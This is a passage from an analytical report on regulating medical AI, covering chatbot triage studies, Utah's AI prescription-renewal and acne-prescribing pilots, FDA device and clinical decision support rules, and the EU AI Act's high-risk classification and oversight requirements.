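Written cases can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. The ChatGPT Health test did not allow clarifying questions, the obvious way to get missing information. Of the free-text responses to the four emergency cases, 60 per cent told the patient to seek more urgent care if some further fact were true, such as a reading they could check. In a real conversation, the patient could have replied with the result.

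Scores also depend on the choice of cases. Six chatbots averaged 89 per cent in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50 per cent. Emergencies are presumably much rarer among people who ask a chatbot about their health.

Doctors don't always agree on the right answer either. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team reviewed 15 answers that had caused disagreement and made a choice within the test's accepted range for only 6. The cases were deliberately difficult, but patients most need correct advice in such cases.

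### Which parts of triage are closed

Responding to a red flag is closed once somebody has asked the question and recorded the answer. If a caller says the patient is unconscious and not breathing, an ambulance should go, and nobody needs to review that decision first. Deciding when to hand over to a clinician can also be closed, as in the NHS rule about callers with no main symptom. A hospital could add other rules, such as requiring a second look at older patients who take drugs that mask vital signs.

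The missing helpline banner shows why these rules, like the limits on a booking agent, should run outside the chatbot. Chatbots still handle crises inconsistently. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), the best of three chatbots gave a complete crisis response in 12 of the 30 cases that needed one.

Turning a patient's story into answers to triage questions is still an open task, because the patient may not know what matters and their words may not fit the questions. The balance between missing emergencies and sending too many people to hospital is also open until a health service chooses it.

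There is a serious case for automating more triage. Nurses miss about a third of critically ill patients, and their accuracy varies between hospitals. Sax and colleagues cite research linking long waits to a higher risk of death, so a system that sorted patients sooner could save lives even if it made some mistakes. At home, the alternative to a chatbot is often the patient's own guess, and in Bean and colleagues' study, people without a chatbot chose the right level of care less than half the time.

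But the nurses' error rate comes from real patients and the chatbots' rates come mostly from invented ones, so the figures do not show which is safer. Emergency department staff can also correct a nurse's mistake by raising the urgency level of a patient who gets worse in the waiting room, while someone whom a chatbot tells to stay at home has no such protection. A model can also repeat the same mistake for everyone with the same illness. For example, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 15 of the 16 versions that listed only symptoms and history.

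Triage tools are harder to monitor than radiology tools, because in radiology the hospital can compare every output with a radiologist's report. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found under-triage rates of 2 to 17 per cent and no serious harm that researchers attributed to the tools. That is encouraging, but harm is easy to miss if nobody follows the patients. In one study it covers, 53 per cent of the people whom a tool directed to emergency care did not go within 48 hours. Some may have ignored good advice, and others may not have needed to go.

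For now, AI can reasonably take a patient's history and flag possible emergencies, while a clinician or a tested script makes any decision to send someone home or let them wait. A health service that wants to go further could first run the AI on real calls without acting on its output, as British researchers did with chest X-rays, and check what happened to the callers it would have kept at home. If few of them were seriously ill, the next step would be a randomised trial, which would have to follow patients who never came to hospital as carefully as those who did.

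## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. In October, a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne.

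Each company's contract with the state specifies which drugs the AI may prescribe, what it must find out before prescribing and when a physician takes over. The contracts are an attempt to make prescribing a closed task.

### The renewal contract

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 medicines and describes each step of a renewal. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose, then searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes the case.

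The AI then asks what the patient takes and why, whether it works, and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it is not allowed to start a new drug or change the treatment plan. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician, in person or remotely. Each renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

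The contract excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs for safety, co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A case goes to a physician if it falls outside clinical guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI.

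Some of these limits are easy to enforce, since a program can compare a drug's name with a list. But the contract specifies neither the guidelines nor how complex a case must be before a physician takes it. It uses physicians' decisions as the standard for the AI, and physicians sometimes disagree. Renewal is therefore only partly a closed task, because its inputs and outputs are mostly fixed but its standard of correctness is not.

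The list is also broader than the word "routine" suggests. It includes vitamin E and a laxative, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding when combined with certain other drugs. The contract also lists spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Doctors normally check for this with blood tests, yet Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring.

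Suppose a woman has taken spironolactone for two years and feels well, but her kidneys have begun to fail. Her pill bottle and prescription history are in order. When the AI asks about blood tests, she says she had one recently, but it was 18 months ago. Her health record would reveal the mistake. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access to such records a condition of the pilot. It weighed the advantages against the fact that clinicians often have little information when they renew prescriptions. Slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board show changes to the pilot, including improved requirements on health records and the removal of one drug.

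### Staged review and the early results

Under the contract, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. They then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The contract names measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

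Other accounts describe a stricter first stage. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The contract lists nine classes, so physicians would verify 2,250 renewals. This would test the AI's renewals of blood thinners much better than checking only the first 250 patients overall, since just a handful of those patients might be taking them.

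Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months, when a physician still reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. For the rest, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97 per cent of the recommendations.

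For every 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would approve about 655 of these and the second about 43 more, leaving 22 that neither approved. Doctronic has publicly cited 97 per cent agreement with doctors, but 91 per cent is the better estimate of how often a single doctor agrees. A second opinion given only after a disagreement can only raise the agreement rate. The second physician would not review the 655 renewals that the first approved, though some of those approvals may be mistakes too.

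According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good result, but the reviewers worked from the information the AI had gathered. If the woman taking spironolactone gave the wrong date for her blood test, the AI and both physicians could all wrongly approve the renewal. To detect such errors, a physician would have to interview some patients separately or check their records. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

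When the AI referred a case on clinical grounds, physicians considered the referral unnecessary 31 per cent of the time. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients the AI turns away needlessly, but the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply to the system in use. Before relaxing the review, the state should require the tuned version to pass the first stage again, much as FDA requires a new submission for significant changes to IDx-DR.

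Later figures suggest that few requests end in an AI renewal. Nonalgorithmic, citing the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, or about a quarter. This is far below the 72 per cent in the earlier results, so the two figures probably measure different things. Some patients may have given up or failed the identity check before the AI could make a recommendation.

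### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot is open to Utah residents aged 18 and over with mild to moderate acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a 10-to-15-minute process, priced from $4.99 a month, in which patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The app calculates an "acne severity score", and patients with severe or complicated acne go to a doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that a clinician handles any other drug and that patients check in weekly.

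The two pilots loosen review in similar stages.

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the patient gets the drug | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, by two physicians each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review after that | 5–10% of renewals a month | 10% of prescriptions a month, plus every referral or side effect |
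| Condition for moving on | Consistent safety, with no stated pass mark | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm and written state approval |

Nolla's conditions are clearer, although a group of 100 patients is too small to reveal rare harms. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The pilot began on 5 October, so the AI cannot move to sampled review before late December 2026.

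A first prescription is a more open task than a renewal because it includes a diagnosis. When Doctronic's AI renews a blood pressure drug, a clinician has already decided what is wrong and which drug to try, and the patient has already taken it. Nolla's AI has to distinguish acne from conditions that can look similar, such as rosacea, which some acne creams irritate. It must also judge how bad the acne is and choose a treatment that the patient may never have used.

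Photographs don't show everything needed to prescribe acne treatment. Doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoid creams, a common acne treatment, during pregnancy, and a face scan does not show whether a patient is pregnant. Acne can also be a sign of a hormonal disorder that needs its own treatment. A cream might clear the patient's skin but leave the disorder undiagnosed, much as IDx-DR can correctly rule out retinopathy without detecting a patient's glaucoma.

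Nolla's task is more open than Doctronic's, but a poor choice of acne cream usually does little harm, and the patient can see whether the acne improves. A blood thinner wrongly renewed by Doctronic could cause a fatal bleed without warning, so some of Doctronic's drugs need closer supervision. Doctronic's pilot would be safer if the level of review depended on the drug, with physicians continuing to approve blood thinners after they had stopped reviewing antihistamines.

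Utah may soon have to supervise less closed tasks. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the state approved two other pilots in October, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, would like to treat patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. A test result could settle part of the diagnosis for those infections, so it would be easier to check than a judgment about a rash from photographs.

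### Waived rules and liability

Utah law normally requires a licence to practise medicine. In 2024 the legislature created an office that can suspend certain rules for a company while the state studies its technology. Under the Doctronic contract, the division that licenses doctors agreed not to penalise the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice, provided the company follows the agreed procedures. Either the state or Doctronic can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

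The division also agreed not to discipline clinicians named as the prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, as long as they had no direct contact with the patient. A renewal can therefore name a prescriber who never reviewed it. *Metis AI* treats the need for a named person to answer for a decision as a barrier to automation. Utah got around that barrier by keeping a named prescriber on the renewal but suspending much of the professional duty that normally comes with that role.

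Patients can still sue, because Doctronic's contract preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms. Doctronic must also protect the state agencies from the cost of claims arising from the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, also forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Doctronic's original contract had no such clause, but according to the state's slides, the company's terms have since changed to clarify liability.

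Utah can suspend only its own rules, and both contracts leave federal law in force. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on federal restraint, which could change.

### The medical board's objections and the case for access

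On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. Without that decision, they said, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for years.

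The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The physician's approval is a good reason not to worry about patients in the first stage, but it does not answer the board's main objection, which applies most strongly once physicians stop approving each renewal. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

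About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that outside security testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and said that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

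A hard stop can exclude a drug, but it cannot detect a patient who lies to get an allowed one. The contract's list of allowed drugs includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Checking prescription records makes such misuse harder because the patient needs an existing prescription.

The strongest argument for the pilot is that many people struggle to get a doctor's approval at all. Doctronic says in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and waits three weeks for an appointment may miss doses and risk a stroke. Doctronic also says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. If so, the board is comparing the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients never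 get, and eight sets of questions may improve on current practice.

But the state has not yet shown that the pilot improves access. In the same update, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later stages. Fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months could not have made much difference to the state's doctors, especially while physicians were checking the AI's work. The state should measure how often patients run out of medicine with and without the service, and whether people in rural counties use it.

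Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has compared the renewal pilot to giving an AI a medical licence. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it held to standards as rigorous as those for doctors. For a short list of drugs, the state could set a narrower exam than the one doctors take. The exam could include test patients who forget things, contradict themselves or mention a symptom only if the AI asks.

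### Adjusting blood pressure drugs

Utah's renewal system is not allowed to change a dose, even if the patient's blood pressure is still too high. Devin Mann and Paul Testa, health informatics leaders at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, expect AI to make such changes without human review within about five years. In MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health*, they describe an AI assistant that already helps adjust medication in their home monitoring programme, though a person is still involved in each change.

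*Titration* means adjusting a dose in steps until a patient reaches a target. Testa argues that it suits automation because the guidelines are well established and home readings are objective. Reaching the target now often takes six to nine months, largely because each small change needs another contact with a clinician. Mann adds that there are too few staff to provide all the care guidelines recommend.

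Titration is more rule-bound than renewing a prescription. Once a doctor has chosen a target and a sequence of drugs, a program can calculate the average reading and look up the next step. Later readings also show within weeks whether each change worked.

But that feedback covers only blood pressure. Suppose a man's readings average 150/90 and the protocol calls for a higher dose. He skips his tablets most days because they make him dizzy, but has told nobody. The program doubles the dose. If he then takes every tablet, his pressure could drop too far and he could fall. The readings were accurate and the program followed the protocol, but the protocol depended on him taking the drug.

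A better protocol would require questions about missed doses and dizziness before every increase, and a recent blood test for drugs that affect the kidneys or potassium levels. Pharmacy records could also show whether the patient had collected his tablets, but not whether he had taken them. If his blood pressure stayed high after two increases, the program should refer him to a clinician instead of trying a third.

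## Where American and European law draw the line

Neither American nor European law has a category of closed tasks. In the United States, whether software needs the FDA's permission depends mainly on its purpose and whether a clinician can check the reasons for its advice. Under the European Union's AI Act, the requirements for a system depend more on where people use it and how much harm it could do there. The two approaches often produce different rules for scheduling and triage.

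### Scheduling software in the United States

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for running a health care facility. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) quotes the law's list of such uses, which includes appointment schedules, admissions, billing and laboratory workflow. A clinic can therefore buy a booking program that the FDA has never examined.

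Congress also told the government to report every two years on the benefits and risks of the exempt software. The fourth report, in 2024, found more benefits than risks. It drew on published studies, interviews and adverse-event reports. The adverse-event reports are unlikely to reveal much about scheduling, because few patients would report an extra half-hour wait as an adverse event.

The exemption depends on what the software is for, so a booking program loses it when it starts to assess symptoms. An agent that finds a free slot on Thursday is doing administrative work. If it also tells a caller with chest pain that Thursday is soon enough, it is giving a patient medical advice, and the FDA regards software that does this as a medical device.

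### Four conditions for advice to clinicians

Congress also exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, explains the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information that clinicians already use and understand, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
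- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Suppose a program reads a patient's record and gives the doctor a list of treatments for high blood pressure, with the guideline behind each one. It would normally be exempt. The table shows how small changes would make it a device.

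| Change to the program | Why it becomes a device |
|---|---|
| It also interprets the patient's heart tracing | It analyses a pattern |
| It sends the list to the patient instead | The user is not a health professional |
| It warns that the patient may be having a heart attack | The doctor has no time to review the reasons |
| It ranks the treatments but hides which facts mattered | The doctor cannot review the reasons |

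Most of this follows from the idea that software can have more freedom when a clinician can check it. The FDA recommends that makers describe the program's data, method and test results in plain language, and that the program point out any missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for this freedom, because the agency expects people in a hurry to rely more on an automated suggestion, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

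Urgency alone can determine whether software is regulated as a medical device. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside device rules, but it becomes a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that searches records for signs of stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and raises an alarm is also a device, even if it doesn't analyse images. So an AI assistant that warns triage nurses about emergencies would normally need the FDA's authorisation, while one that books follow-up appointments would not.

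The FDA's January guidance is lenient on software that gives a single answer. A program that names one antibiotic, for example, does more than offer options, so strictly it fails the condition about directing a doctor's judgement. The FDA says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to the law firm Covington in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the agency's 2022 guidance added limits the law did not contain. The change is reasonable when there is one right answer, but somebody has to know that before the program runs, and a doctor who sees a single suggestion has less reason to think about alternatives.

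The rule about images, by contrast, depends on the input, not on whether anyone can check the output. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary can fall outside device rules. If it also measures a lump on the scan, it is a device, even though the radiologist could easily measure the lump again. The FDA also applies the rule to photographs taken for non-medical purposes if software analyses them for a medical one. The rule is crude, but it suits retinal screening, where no doctor could follow how a neural network gets from pixels to a diagnosis.

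None of this supports light oversight of exempt software. The software is exempt on the assumption that a clinician considers each recommendation, so a hospital that stopped reviewing them would remove the reason for the exemption. Some of the exempt tasks are also very open. One FDA example is a program that drafts a treatment plan for someone with cognitive impairment, taking into account their other illnesses and preferences. That is close to the oncologist's task, and it is exempt from device rules only because a professional revises and finalises the plan.

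### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous services

American billing codes classify medical AI services differently, by how much of the doctor's work the software does. The classification is in Appendix S of *Current Procedural Terminology* (CPT), a set of codes that the American Medical Association publishes and doctors use to bill insurers. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Category | What the software does | Who interprets the result | Example |
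|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without drawing conclusions | A doctor | Marking possible lumps on a scan |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to give a clinically meaningful result | A doctor | Estimating blood flow through a narrowed artery |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion | The software | IDx-DR |

Appendix S splits the autonomous category into three levels. At the lowest, the software offers a conclusion that a doctor can contest and that takes effect only if the doctor acts on it. At the middle level, the software starts the next step but alerts a doctor, who can override it. At the highest, it starts treatment or other management, and a doctor who disagrees has to intervene to stop it. IDx-DR seems to belong at the lowest level, because someone at the clinic must still arrange the referral. Doctronic's prescription renewals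 in Utah would be nearer the highest level once physicians stopped approving them beforehand, because each prescription would go to the pharmacy unless someone objected.

The levels are useful because, without them, "autonomous" could mean either issuing a report or writing a prescription. But they are based on what the doctor does and don't require a service to be accurate to any particular degree. They also don't indicate whether a task is closed. Marking lumps on a scan is assistive, but its inputs, outputs and standard can be as fixed as those of IDx-DR, which is autonomous.

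### What FDA clearance shows

FDA clearance is some evidence that a task is closed, but poor evidence that it needs little supervision. A maker has to state an intended use, which limits the patients, inputs and outputs, and has to compare the device with some standard. But most cleared tools help a person who still does the reading. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was quantitative image analysis, such as measuring something on a scan. A hospital that dispensed with the radiologist would be using such a tool in a way that its clearance does not cover.

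Clearance also doesn't require a trial showing that a device improves patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, one that recruits patients and then follows a plan set in advance. Twelve devices had results posted in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had been evaluated mainly on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit.

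Radiology had the widest gap, with 1,059 devices and three linked trials. Most makers use the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an earlier one. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that weak evidence can carry over from one device to the next, since the earlier device may have had little testing itself. They also blame financial incentives, because investors reward clearance and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it helps patients.

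The paper's title claims more than its method can establish. The researchers found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages, which are written when a device is cleared. They also ran an automated search for publications by device name, but they could still have missed trials that began after clearance. The Houston stroke trial, for instance, tested software that was already on the market. The number of devices with good evidence is therefore probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. The paper's table also lists 4 of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective.

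*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also supports that conclusion. It covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. Only six of their FDA summaries reported a randomised trial, and nearly half reported no study design.

A device doesn't always need a trial that measures patients' outcomes. If a disease has an effective treatment and doctors reliably give it, finding more cases accurately should help. But plausible benefits don't always appear in practice. In the LungIMPACT trial, reading suspicious X-rays sooner did not get patients diagnosed significantly earlier. When a device will get less supervision, its buyer needs to know more about what happens to patients after it gives a result.

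Some of the failures that Abulibdeh and colleagues describe involve software that hospitals adopted without FDA clearance. One example is Epic's sepsis model, which more than half of US hospitals used. It missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. Its failure is a good reason to treat sepsis alarms as devices, as the January guidance does, but it is weak evidence about the devices that the FDA has cleared.

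The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports a study of 950 authorised devices. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, were involved in 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall may involve only a software update, so these figures do not show how many patients were injured. But a hospital would be unwise to give a device its lightest supervision in the device's first year.

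Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that, among 903 authorised devices, those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high as others, but plausible values ranged from 0.97 to 10.7, so the data do not quite rule out the possibility of no difference. A real difference would make sense, because fixing a device's intended use closes the task on paper, but users can reopen it, for example by screening the eyes of a patient who is too young for the software.

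### Generative AI devices

Generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests, is harder to regulate by intended use. A retinal camera supplies the same kind of picture every time, but a patient can ask a chatbot anything. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is concerned that open-ended inputs and variable outputs make it harder to know where a device's intended use ends.

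On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The public had until 19 October to comment.

Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper would rate each function on two scales. The first is how much the software does, from informing someone, to directing them to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Risk rises along both scales, and the FDA would ask for more evidence as it does.

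Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only produces text. Among tasks the software carries out without a human, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A task can therefore rank fairly low even with no human involved, if it has a definite test result and a mistake would do little harm.

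For chatbots that people use for triage, the FDA would not consider advice less directive because it included "talk to your doctor." A function could move up the consequence scale if patients use it, because they often can't tell whether the output is right. The FDA would also count errors in both directions, so a chatbot that sent everybody to the emergency department would fail. This is a sensible way to address the problem with tests in which half the cases are emergencies.

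The FDA's approach to evaluation borrows from how medicine trains and licenses doctors. A maker would first run the finished product through standard tests of knowledge, safety and reliability. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by using old patient records, running the software silently alongside normal care, hiring actors to play patients, or holding a prospective trial. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice".

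Lenz, who advises device companies, objects that the paper never explains how a maker should set pass marks for software whose outputs vary. This serious gap also keeps many of these tasks open. A panel can set a standard afterwards for the cases it sees, but it cannot settle in advance what counts as a correct reply to every possible patient. Covington adds in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would need, or which generative AI functions are devices.

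The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly favours this. It points out that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one population, and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but been reluctant to make them. The case for the trade is strong where errors are found quickly, as with a wrong appointment, but much weaker for missed cancers, because a screening site might need years to notice a modest fall in detection.

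One way around the problem is to keep the open part of a device from making the decision. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from the company UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. Someone can check the protocol before anyone uses it. But the conversation still has to collect the right facts, so tests of such a device should include patients who leave things out, like the man who secretly skipped his blood pressure tablets.

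Some generative AI devices are reaching patients through an FDA pilot. *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes the scheme, which is open to digital devices in general for use in a Medicare payment programme for chronic disease. The FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. In return, makers must collect and report performance data, and the agency expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not have the potential for serious risk to patients.

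Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists four participants, two of which, Cadence Solutions and Limbic, use generative AI. Cadence's product helps doctors and nurses adjust blood pressure drugs for adults with stage 2 hypertension. It will therefore produce evidence on the dose changes that NYU Langone's leaders expect AI to make alone, although in the pilot a clinician will still be in charge.

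Buyers cannot take a place in the pilot as evidence that the agency has cleared a device. When the first company joined in July, the agency said in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it had not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for the uses in the pilot.

### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act.

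The list includes triage and some scheduling, two of the supposedly safe examples. Under essential services, it names "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", along with systems that assess emergency calls or decide which ambulance goes first. Under employment, it names systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Legislators judged these uses by the harm to people when they go wrong. Someone whom a triage system wrongly rates as non-urgent may die, however narrow the software's task is.

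Ordinary appointment booking is not on the list, and a roster program that only fills shifts and follows rest-hour rules probably is not either. A program that gave unpopular shifts to the nurses with the most sick leave would be covered, because it uses their behaviour. The Yamanashi hospital's program would be harder to classify in Europe. It pairs novices with mentors and keeps certain nurses apart, and lawyers could disagree about whether experience or a bad working relationship is a personal characteristic.

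The Act's preamble excludes from its definition of AI any system that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A telephone script like NHS Pathways might therefore fall outside the Act, while a trained model that made the same decisions would be high-risk. That difference is defensible because people can inspect a script line by line, but a bad script can hurt just as many callers as a bad model.

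The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

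Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing decisions. The system must fit one of four descriptions, and the Act's preamble gives examples.

| What the system is for | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories, or spotting duplicates |
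| Improving the result of work a person has finished | Polishing the language of a document |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern |
| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files |

Many closed tasks would not qualify as a "narrow procedural task", although the terms sound alike. For example, the rule that sends an ambulance to someone who is unconscious and not breathing is closed, but it also determines what happens to the patient, so software that applies it influences the outcome as much as software can.

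The preamble's first example of a narrow procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data. This might mean copying names and dates from letters into a table in an office, but in telephone triage it means deciding whether "sort of breathing" counts as a yes. That decision is the most open part of the job and the easiest place to make a fatal mistake, yet a company could try to present software that makes it as mere data entry.

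Draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026 would make that difficult. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemptions do not apply to a system that forms part of a larger one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This expressly includes AI agents. Software that fed a caller's answers to a triage program would therefore be judged together with it. The rule is a good one for scheduling agents too, since steps that look harmless individually can cause harm in combination.

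A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption, as William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. Under EU law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Triage software that uses a patient's details to predict how ill they are will usually be profiling, and so will a roster program that predicts which nurses are likely to call in sick.

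Makers decide whether their system qualifies for the exemption, and must register it in an EU database if they claim that it does. They may interpret the exemption too generously, but the authorities can see who has claimed it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026)). The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

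### What the oversight duty requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Oversight measures should match the risk, the setting and how autonomously the system operates.

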